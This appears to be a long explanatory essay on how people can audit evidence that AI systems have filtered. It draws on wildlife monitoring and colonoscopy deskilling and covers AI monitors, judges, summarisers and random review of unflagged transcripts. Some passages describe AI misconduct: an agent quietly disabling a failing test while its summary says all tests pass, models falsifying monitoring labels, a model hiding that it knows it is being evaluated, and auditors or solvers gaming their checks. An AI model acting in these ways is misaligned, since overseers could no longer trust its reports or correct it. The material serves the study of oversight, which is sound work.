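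*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The researchers, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

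The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the results were a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

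If auditors' skill fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, an auditor who used to catch 90% of a classifier's mistakes would catch 71%. For a classifier with a true error rate of 8%, the error rate measured in the audit would then fall from 7.2% to 5.7%.

But the colonoscopy study wasn't an experiment on deskilling, and its second period included fewer women and more sedated patients. Zhou thinks the adjustments probably did not remove every difference between the two sets of patients. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later examinations took place without AI. The study doesn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and they find fewer when they look more quickly. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was practically unchanged, so any harm may have been limited to less dangerous growths.

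Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over into unaided examinations, the doctors could probably correct it faster than they could relearn a lost skill, but an audit done before they corrected it would still miss errors.

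The software also has benefits. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital that always uses the software might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill, but auditing the software requires people who can find what it misses.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a software library none had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the code for them. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI.

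The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most like auditing because it involves finding what is wrong with existing code. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. People who asked it for explanations tended to score better than people who had it write everything. However, participants chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more interested in learning.

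Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the experiment covered one software library in a single session. Participants took the quiz immediately afterward, so the results don't show whether the gap would last. The quiz also measured how well people learned something new, not whether experienced programmers or botanists forget what they already know.

### Testing the auditors

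A programme can measure *m* by testing its auditors. Suppose it hides 50 records with known wrong labels in an ordinary audit, and the auditors catch 30, or 60%. If they reject few correct labels, dividing the reported 4.8% by 0.6 gives the true error rate of 8%. With only 50 planted records, *m* is uncertain, and the corrected rate could plausibly be from about 6.5% to 10%. That range is still much better than an interval that excludes the true rate. The planted mistakes must be as hard to spot as the real ones, because using obvious mistakes would make the programme overestimate how many real ones its auditors catch.

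Tests held outside the audit can help decide who should do it. *A study found effective learning of bird identification skills* (Klvanova, 2024) describes a teaching programme for 798 students from nine European countries. Among 94 students who took an online test and a field test at about the same time, the two scores correlated at 0.74. The researchers concluded that the online test could qualify volunteers for bird censuses. That is reasonable for screening, but the online score doesn't predict a good deal of the variation in field performance. The correlation also describes how the scores rank people, so a programme can't use it to estimate how many birds someone with a given online score would miss in a forest.

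The same programme gives some evidence that teaching works. In 2018, the 61 students who took all four of its tests scored much higher on the final exam than on the first test. However, this compares students only with their own earlier scores, and those who stayed for all four tests were probably keener than most.

A programme could check whether its auditors have got worse over the years by keeping a batch of recordings from its first audit and having its current auditors label them blind. If the original team found classifier mistakes in 8% of the recordings and the current team finds them in 5%, the classifier can't be responsible for the difference, because neither the recordings nor its labels for them have changed.

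Some species can't be identified with certainty from a photograph or a sound, so an archive of recordings isn't enough for them. Biologists traditionally keep voucher specimens, which are preserved plants or animals that let later experts check an identification. Vouchers also provide well-supported labels for planted test records. Collecting them harms rare animals, so biologists may have to use a feather or DNA sample instead. Museum specimens can also be mislabelled, so experts would need to re-examine the ones a programme uses for testing.

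### Keeping people in practice

Preserving field skill costs money, and the case for spending it is stronger if skilled people still find things that software misses. A researcher and staff at the Schoodic Institute compared people with Merlin, and the American Ornithological Society published the results. In 144 paired counts, the people made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. A person was 72% more likely than Merlin to detect a bird within range.

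After the colonoscopy study, experts called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance, according to The Decoder. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them, and its design gives some reason for doubt. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors performed 648 examinations without it over three months, about 34 each on average, and the detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it.

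Practice may work better if people find out what they missed. Auditors in blind audits already label records without AI, so with little extra work a second expert could show them their mistakes after they save their labels. A monitoring network could test this by randomly assigning half of its auditors to receive feedback for a year, then comparing how many planted mistakes each group catches.

None of this helps where there are no experts to practise. CETAF and its partners propose regular European research funding for the insect groups most at risk of losing their specialists. They also suggest a new natural history museum or insect research institute for Romania, which has many insects and few people who study them. The evidence that funding would help is indirect. Wealthier countries generally have more taxonomists, but Ireland and Luxembourg are rich and still have too few. Pernat and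 colleagues point out that learning to identify species from field guides and scientific literature takes years, if not decades, so paid posts would not produce auditors quickly.

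## Where AI stands between human overseers and AI systems

Companies that develop AI also produce more material than their skilled staff can read, and like the ecologists, they have software go through it first. A wildlife classifier attaches a label and a score to a photograph, but the filters in AI oversight often write sentences as well, so an overseer may read an AI's account of an event without seeing the record of it. The table lists five kinds of these filters.

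| Filter | What goes in | What the overseer sees | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Transcripts of conversations or agents' work | Flagged transcripts, often with a score and a short reason | Unflagged transcripts |
| AI judge | A transcript or answer, and criteria for scoring it | A verdict, or an average over many verdicts | The cases behind the average |
| Summariser | Hours of an agent's commands, results and messages | A few paragraphs | Every step the summary omits |
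| AI auditor | A model, and a question about how it behaves | A report with selected examples | Most of the test transcripts, and every test the auditor didn't think of |
| Activation translator | Numbers from inside a running model | A description in ordinary language | Whatever the description fails to capture |

### Monitors and judges

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that a monitor's alarm can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. AI monitors are nevertheless now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build them from their own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Monitors miss agents in settings they don't cover, and monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first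 among the claims that outside evaluators should test, meaning that monitors run everywhere the company uses agents.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published details of a monitor for harmful user requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, prompts the model to assess the conversation it has just had. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

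On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure recall against another AI's verdicts, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both systems miss. The agreed empties in Doñana pose the same problem, except that here neither verdict comes from an expert. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is good evidence that it is useful and that the other methods have gaps.

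Flags are also less reliable when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, only about 7% of flags would be correct. Reviewers would then rely on the priority score to decide which flags to open, and low-scoring ones might go unread, like the conversations Claude never flagged. Self-assessment has another weakness that a separate monitor may avoid. If a user convinces Claude that a harmful request is innocent, Claude will be assessing a request it already believes is innocent.

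Monitoring labels can also be wrong because an AI system has tampered with them, a risk that doesn't arise with wildlife classifiers. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists models falsifying such labels among its July 2026 case studies.

An AI judge usually scores every case, and people see the totals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. The graph of these results shows one point for each model and task type, and none of the individual sessions.

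Much of that rise is probably real, since the models improved on many other tests over the same period. But the definition depends on users noticing mistakes. If they check less of the agent's work, they will correct fewer mistakes, and the success rate can rise even if the work doesn't improve.

Another Claude model reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. When staff ran it on old changes, they found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The engineers and checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs. The test can't cover bugs that haven't yet caused an incident.

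### Summaries and AI auditors

An agent can work for hours, and reading everything it did may take longer than checking the result. Many overseers therefore ask another model what happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", as writing that staff working with the company's Astra model have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first one.

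Suppose an agent runs 600 commands overnight to speed up a program, and at command 412 it switches off a test that keeps failing. In the morning, the overseer reads in a summary that the program is 40% faster and that all active tests pass. Both statements are true, and an overseer who doesn't know about the switched-off test has no reason to ask about it. A wrongly discarded photograph stays in the archive as a separate item that an audit can sample, but this command is one line in a long log, and nothing in the log shows that the summary left it out.

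Recall is also harder to define for a summary than for a classifier, because there is no fixed list of things to find. People would have to read some whole runs without seeing the summaries, write down the events an overseer should know about, and count how many the summaries mention. That would be slow, but a modest random sample of runs would give a first estimate.

An AI auditor influences what evidence exists. It typically puts the model under test into an invented situation, studies the response and decides what to try next. The person who commissioned the audit gets a report and perhaps the most striking transcripts. Researchers can test such auditors by giving them a model with a known flaw, much as a monitoring programme can plant wrong labels to test its human auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni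 and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with a tool for translating the model's internal activity did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had produced the flaw.

Finding a planted flaw shows that the auditor can find flaws of that sort. A clean report on an ordinary model is harder to interpret. If people drew 300 situations at random from the model's real use and found no misconduct, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%. The situations an auditor invents aren't a random sample, so they support no such bound, however many there are. Inventing situations may still be the better way to find rare misconduct, just as reviewing ten high-scoring clips per site turned up more howler monkeys than reviewing ten random ones.

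### Translating a model's internal activity

Monitors and judges that work from transcripts depend on the model writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic and others worry this evidence is getting weaker, because more of the model's thinking may go unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

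The alternative is to look inside. While a language model runs, it represents what it is processing as activations, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two further language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *t*, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*:

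*h* → *t* → *ĥ*

Training adjusts both to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. *ĥ* is produced from the text alone, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Any remaining difference between *h* and *ĥ* is information the text did not convey.

The training doesn't directly reward the text for being true or even readable. It doesn't penalize a sentence that would mislead a person, as long as the reconstructor recovers the right numbers from it. Even so, in the researchers' tests on three Claude models, the texts became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, including other ways of studying the model's internals, which was the right precaution because the tool's output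 reads fluently whether or not it is accurate.

Lindsey writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An overseer who relies on one of these monitors may be two steps away from the model, because one AI system describes the activations and another may decide which descriptions to flag for a person.

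### How much people still read

This would matter little if overseers also regularly read the underlying material. In software development, where the evidence is best, they seem to be reading a shrinking share of it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read every line. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

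Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude "led" 26% of research and development work. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve output without understanding it.

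Researchers have also described this change. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic at a stage where automatic checks guard the code and people manage by exception, so they mainly see what has passed through a filter. These remarks come from a handful of people, partly on social media, and don't show how common this reliance on models is.

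Bodkin and colleagues looked for a broader measure in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The data covered 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per quarter.

Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The clearest drop was among 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% later. Among projects active throughout, the later figure was 40%, so some of the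 drop came from changes in which projects were in the data.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for other pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

Reviewers may still be working as much as before, however. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or nearly three times as much. With 36–46% as many comments per line, that works out to about the same number of comments as before or slightly more. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of contributions, but it suggests that human attention stayed roughly constant while the code grew. Other factors may explain part of the fall in comments per line. Reviewers may have less to say about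 cleaner code, leave routine remarks to software, or read carefully without commenting. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of AI companies, where most of the concern lies.

### People checking an AI's answers

People who review an AI's output often already know what the AI concluded, which may anchor their own judgment. In ecology, researchers have warned about this anchoring more often than they have measured it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to it in two experiments on scalable oversight.

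The first had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Participants gave their own estimate, questioned a language model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was right most of the time. Each person's four questions included exactly three that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

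Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, which was still significantly lower than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. The published counts show why. Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, or 37.5%. They must also have ended up without the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had it. In the notation used earlier for auditors, *e* is the AI's error rate, *m* the share of its mistakes that people miss, and *a* the share of its correct answers that they reject. Checking improves on simply accepting every answer only if

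*e*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *e*)*a*

Here the left side is about 9 percentage points and the right side about 13, which accounts for the fall from 75% to 71%.

The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, checking would have gained 2 points and lost 17. People who catch 37.5% of a 95%-accurate model's mistakes lower overall accuracy if they reject more than about 2% of its correct answers. In practice, they would probably defer more to a better model, so they would wrongly reject fewer answers but also catch fewer mistakes.

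Not all of the 72 successes came from skilled investigation by participants. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

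Half of the participants had also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation started. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more. They moved less towards the model's original answer, raising the odds they gave it about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though this comparison was exploratory. Showing both sides may therefore be an easy way to protect against undue deference, at least where there are only two sides.

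The second experiment gave people much better conditions. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, for a total of roughly 1,700 hours. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

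The group with the list averaged 73% and the other group 74%, so the list did not help, and both groups would have scored 75% by always deferring to the AI. In the first wave of participants, the group with the list was slightly less accurate (72% compared with 74%), but this difference did not recur in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and pay. People in both groups grew more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, so an overseer's growing confidence is a poor sign that checking has worked.

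These results conflict with a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that people did well by answering from their own knowledge when they could and accepting the model's answer otherwise. If so, the benefit came from knowledge the model lacked, and that benefit will shrink as models learn more.

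The participants weren't experts, and the models are several generations old. Specialists working in their own field should catch more mistakes, but current models are likely to be more consistent, which would make their mistakes harder to notice. The experiments support the limited conclusion that giving someone an AI's answer and time to check it does not guarantee that the check adds anything.

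### How an agent's account changes an AI judge's verdict

AI judges can also react to how an agent presents its work. Agents commonly return an answer with an account of the steps they took, and that account need not match what they did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found something other than the carelessness one might expect a confident account to cause in a judge.

The researchers wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements, such as price and good service. Each task had a correct version and one in which the restaurant failed exactly one requirement. Five AI models acted as judges, accepting or rejecting each recommendation. They always saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the failure in the faulty version. The researchers varied the account of the assistant's work, from none to a detailed list of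 checks. The most elaborate account also included a claim that the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement, which in the faulty version was the one the restaurant failed. Repeated runs produced 4,551 usable verdicts.

They analysed these with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell good work from bad from how readily it rejects work of either kind. The hit rate is the judge's recall for faulty recommendations, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then

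*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to reject. The table shows the average results when the reviews did not state which restaurant they described.

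| Account shown to the judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed checks | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed checks with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges still caught nearly all the faulty recommendations, but they rejected more good ones as the accounts became more thorough. The effect varied greatly between models. An Alibaba model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates of two Claude models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

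In about 60% of the mistaken rejections, the judge's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint and, with the most elaborate account, cut the Alibaba model's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. A pipeline that gathers evidence under headings and drops the names would recreate the problem. Even with the names added, three of the five models rejected more good work as the account grew longer.

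An overseer who reads only rejections would notice the false alarms but might not guess that the wording of the agents' reports had caused them. The judge's confidence would not always help either. The Alibaba model's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are faulty, the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only when a missed fault is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Faults are usually rarer than that. If 5% of the recommendations were faulty, and the rates of missed faults and false alarms stayed the same, a missed fault would have to be about 285 times as bad.

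The experiment provides little evidence on whether an elaborate account can hide a fault. The evidence against each faulty recommendation was always visible, and hit rates were so close to 100% that they had hardly any room to change. In a long agent run, the decisive evidence may be buried or absent, and an elaborate account might then have the effect people originally feared.

### Checking AI judges and automatic graders against people

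Chen and colleagues also used two AI judges to sort the 934 stated reasons for mistaken rejections into categories. The judges agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Two people then sorted 103 of the reasons without seeing the AI's labels. They agreed with each other at 0.87, but with the AI judges only at 0.71 to 0.76.

That is still good agreement, and it supports the main finding. But the two AI judges came from the same model family and agreed with each other more closely than either did with the people. Anyone using the second AI to validate the first would have overestimated how well the first one's labels matched human judgement.

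Human checks can reveal much larger gaps. Programmers often test coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check solutions to real problems from open-source projects. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The Decoder reports that they would not have merged about half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

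METR also tested the maintainers by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports its results as a percentage of that baseline, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Without this comparison, a reader might have blamed the AI for rejections that reflect how strict or inconsistent the maintainers are.

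The finding doesn't mean that half of the passing solutions failed to work, because maintainers could also reject a solution for being badly written, which the tests were not designed to judge, or for breaking other code in a way the tests missed. The tests' precision depends on whether the target is code that fixes the problem or code that a project would keep. OpenAI has also stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training.

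Reviewing solutions that passed can't show how many good ones the tests rejected. OpenAI found that the tests also reject valid solutions, because developers often wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix.

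## Auditing AI-filtered evidence when overseeing AI

People who read only the transcripts that an AI has flagged can't tell how many harmful ones it missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review with this limitation. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of harmful biological content, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is useful evidence about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 missed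 harmful chats.

An ecologist would add a random sample of the unflagged chats and have people label them without seeing the AI's verdict. Researchers have tried both steps on AI output, mostly with tens or hundreds of records. A wildlife programme would also repeat the audit whenever the model or the monitor changed, and comparisons between models cover part of this step. Finally, it would keep its reviewers in practice without AI, which is still a proposal in AI oversight.

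### Random review of unflagged output

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automatic detectors and an AI judge to find mistreatment in conversations between people and AI systems. One of the paper's authors also read 29 items that the detectors had not flagged and found mistreatment in four, or 13.8% (interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The true uncertainty is probably larger because the items came in clusters. Estimating recall from this rate would also require knowing how many items the detectors flagged and how many they did not.

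To check the AI judge in the same paper, the author labelled the first rows of each file rather than a random sample. In one file, five of the seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tries. The paper discloses this and warns that the judge's agreement with the author's labels on those rows doesn't represent the whole file.

Reading long agent transcripts is slow, so *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used a second AI model for most of the checking. The second model rescanned 1,245 runs in which the first had looked for a particular fault and found none. It flagged five runs, and people confirmed that all five had the fault. The first model's miss rate was therefore at least 0.40%, but it could be higher because people did not read the 1,240 runs on which the models agreed. If people had read a random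 sample of 300 of those runs and found no faults, they could have estimated that at most about a dozen misses remained.

A small audit can also show which records people should label next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked an Alibaba model's labels for LinkedIn records against people's blind readings, which served as the ground truth. The first 350 audited records contained 62 misses and eight false positives. Misses accounted for about 91% of the bias in the final statistical result, so the paper's method directs further labelling to the unflagged records. With an added rule based on location, the same number of records contained 28 misses and 12 false positives. Misses then caused about half of the bias, and the method splits further labelling between flagged and unflagged records. The estimate of half is rough, with a 90% interval from 13% to 84%.

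### Blind labels and AI judges

People who label transcripts blind should also work from the transcripts themselves, because a summary may leave out the event that matters. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers to read some raw transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more. Skimming suits some purposes, but a labeler who skimmed the transcript in the earlier example would miss the agent switching off a failing test at command 412 of 600.

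It is tempting to spend the human labels on measuring an AI judge's errors, then let the judge score everything else. Let *q* be the share of answers that the judge accepts, *s* the share of correct answers that it accepts, and *α* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true accuracy *θ* is then

*θ* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

If the judge accepts 80% of all answers, and it accepts 95% of correct ones and 40% of wrong ones, the true accuracy is 73%. If it actually accepts 45% of wrong ones, the true accuracy is 70%. The correction therefore depends on how well people have measured the judge's error rates, which also requires labels.

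Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared calibrating an AI judge with human labels to having people check a random sample of answers. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and test subject. Calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels in only six pairs, and in none on a second set of questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so even a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 80% accurate.

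The comparison favours the judge in one respect by leaving out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on. But it treats the two approaches as alternatives, whereas prediction-powered inference combines human labels with AI predictions for the same records.

Judges do better at ranking several systems, because a judge that is equally lenient towards all of them can still put them in the right order. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), trusted labels for 5% of the data gave 94% ranking accuracy at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The paper also shows that estimates are most precise when the share of the budget spent on trusted labels equals the share of the variance that comes from calibrating the judge. By that rule, 5% was too few labels.

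### Sending some unflagged answers to a judge

An AI monitor can also stop flagging mistakes. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor had less to gain from checking as the solver improved. Just over halfway through training, the auditor raised no flag 99.7% of the time, although the solver was still making mistakes. Anyone relying on the number of flags would have thought the solver was almost perfect.

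Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that would expose this. The solver submits an answer or abstains, and the auditor flags any answer it believes is wrong. A judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with probability *ρ*. The judge can be a person, a debate between AI systems, or some other evaluator outside the two models' control. If the judge finds a mistake in an unflagged answer, training can penalise both the solver for making it and the auditor for missing it.

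The random draw takes place after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model can see the result. If the solver could predict which answers the judge would see, it could learn to be careful only with those. The auditor could likewise learn to audit properly only when its work would be checked. This also keeps the statistics simple, because an answer's chance of selection depends only on whether the auditor flagged it.

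In an invented example, the solver submits 10,000 answers, the auditor flags 500, and *ρ* is 2%. The judge sees all 500 flagged answers and about 190 of the others. If it finds mistakes in 300 flagged answers and four unflagged ones, each of those four stands for 50, and the estimated total is

300 + 4 / 0.02 = 500 mistakes

One more mistake among the 190 would raise the total to 550, so a small *ρ* saves work but makes the estimate noisy. The estimate also depends on the judge's labels. If the judge misses a certain kind of mistake, sending it more answers won't help. Agarwal and colleagues add that answers the judge never checked should not enter the training data as verified.

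Random review alone may do little to discourage mistakes. Let *G* be the difference in reward between avoiding and receiving a bad verdict, and *Ω* the advantage that training otherwise gives to persuasive wrong answers. The judge sees a share *q*<sub>M</sub> of wrong answers and *q*<sub>A</sub> of right ones, and rejects shares *κ*<sub>tp</sub> and *κ*<sub>fp</sub> of the ones it sees. If the solver reliably gives the kind of answer it aims for, training favours right answers only when

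*G* (*q*<sub>M</sub> *κ*<sub>tp</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub> *κ*<sub>fp</sub>) > *Ω*

Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, with *ρ* still at 2%. If the auditor never flags anything, *G* has to be more than 62 times *Ω*. If the auditor flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, 1.4 times is enough. Random review therefore works best as a check on an auditor that already catches most wrong answers.

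The protocol is a proposal that Agarwal and colleagues did not test. In their experiments, they ran every solution against automatic tests, so they always had a verdict. They found that adjusting the rewards during training could roughly halve the rate of wrong answers. This result is encouraging for the general approach, but it is not evidence about how well random review would work with a fallible judge.

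### What a clean sample of transcripts can rule out

The amount of random review needed rises very quickly as misconduct gets rarer. Suppose a monitor leaves a million transcripts unflagged, and people read 3,000 of them at random without finding any misconduct. By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the million, or 1,000 transcripts, could still contain some. The table shows how much review it would take to lower that limit, assuming ten minutes per transcript.

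| Misses still possible after a clean sample | Transcripts to read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

The figure in the last row is slightly too high because the rule assumes the sample is a small part of the whole. The correct figure is about 260,000 transcripts, or 43,000 hours, which would still take more than 20 people a year to review. Ten minutes per transcript is also optimistic for an agent that has worked overnight.

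These limits hold only if reviewers recognise misconduct whenever they read it. If they overlook 40% of it, reviewing 3,000 transcripts is only as informative as a perfect review of 1,800, and about 1,700 misses remain possible. If exactly one of the million transcripts is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

Real reviews can be far larger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic used AI to sweep 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If people read a random sample of 3,000 from the remaining 472 million and found no incidents, the sweep could still have missed about 472,000. The four incidents were too rare for anyone to find by random reading, so the AI sweep was necessary, but that rarity also makes its recall hard to check.

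#### Stratifying by risk

Reviewers can get more from the same hours by sampling more heavily where a miss would do the most harm. Perhaps 20,000 of the million transcripts come from agents that could change training code or use important passwords. Reading about 5,200 of these at random and finding nothing would rule out ten or more misses among them, and would take under 900 hours. A smaller sample of the other 980,000 would give only a loose limit on the number of misses there, but those misses should matter less.

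Auditors should group transcripts by what each agent was able to do, as recorded by the system that grants access. If the monitor decided which transcripts were risky, it could miss the worst ones and put them in the group that people hardly read.

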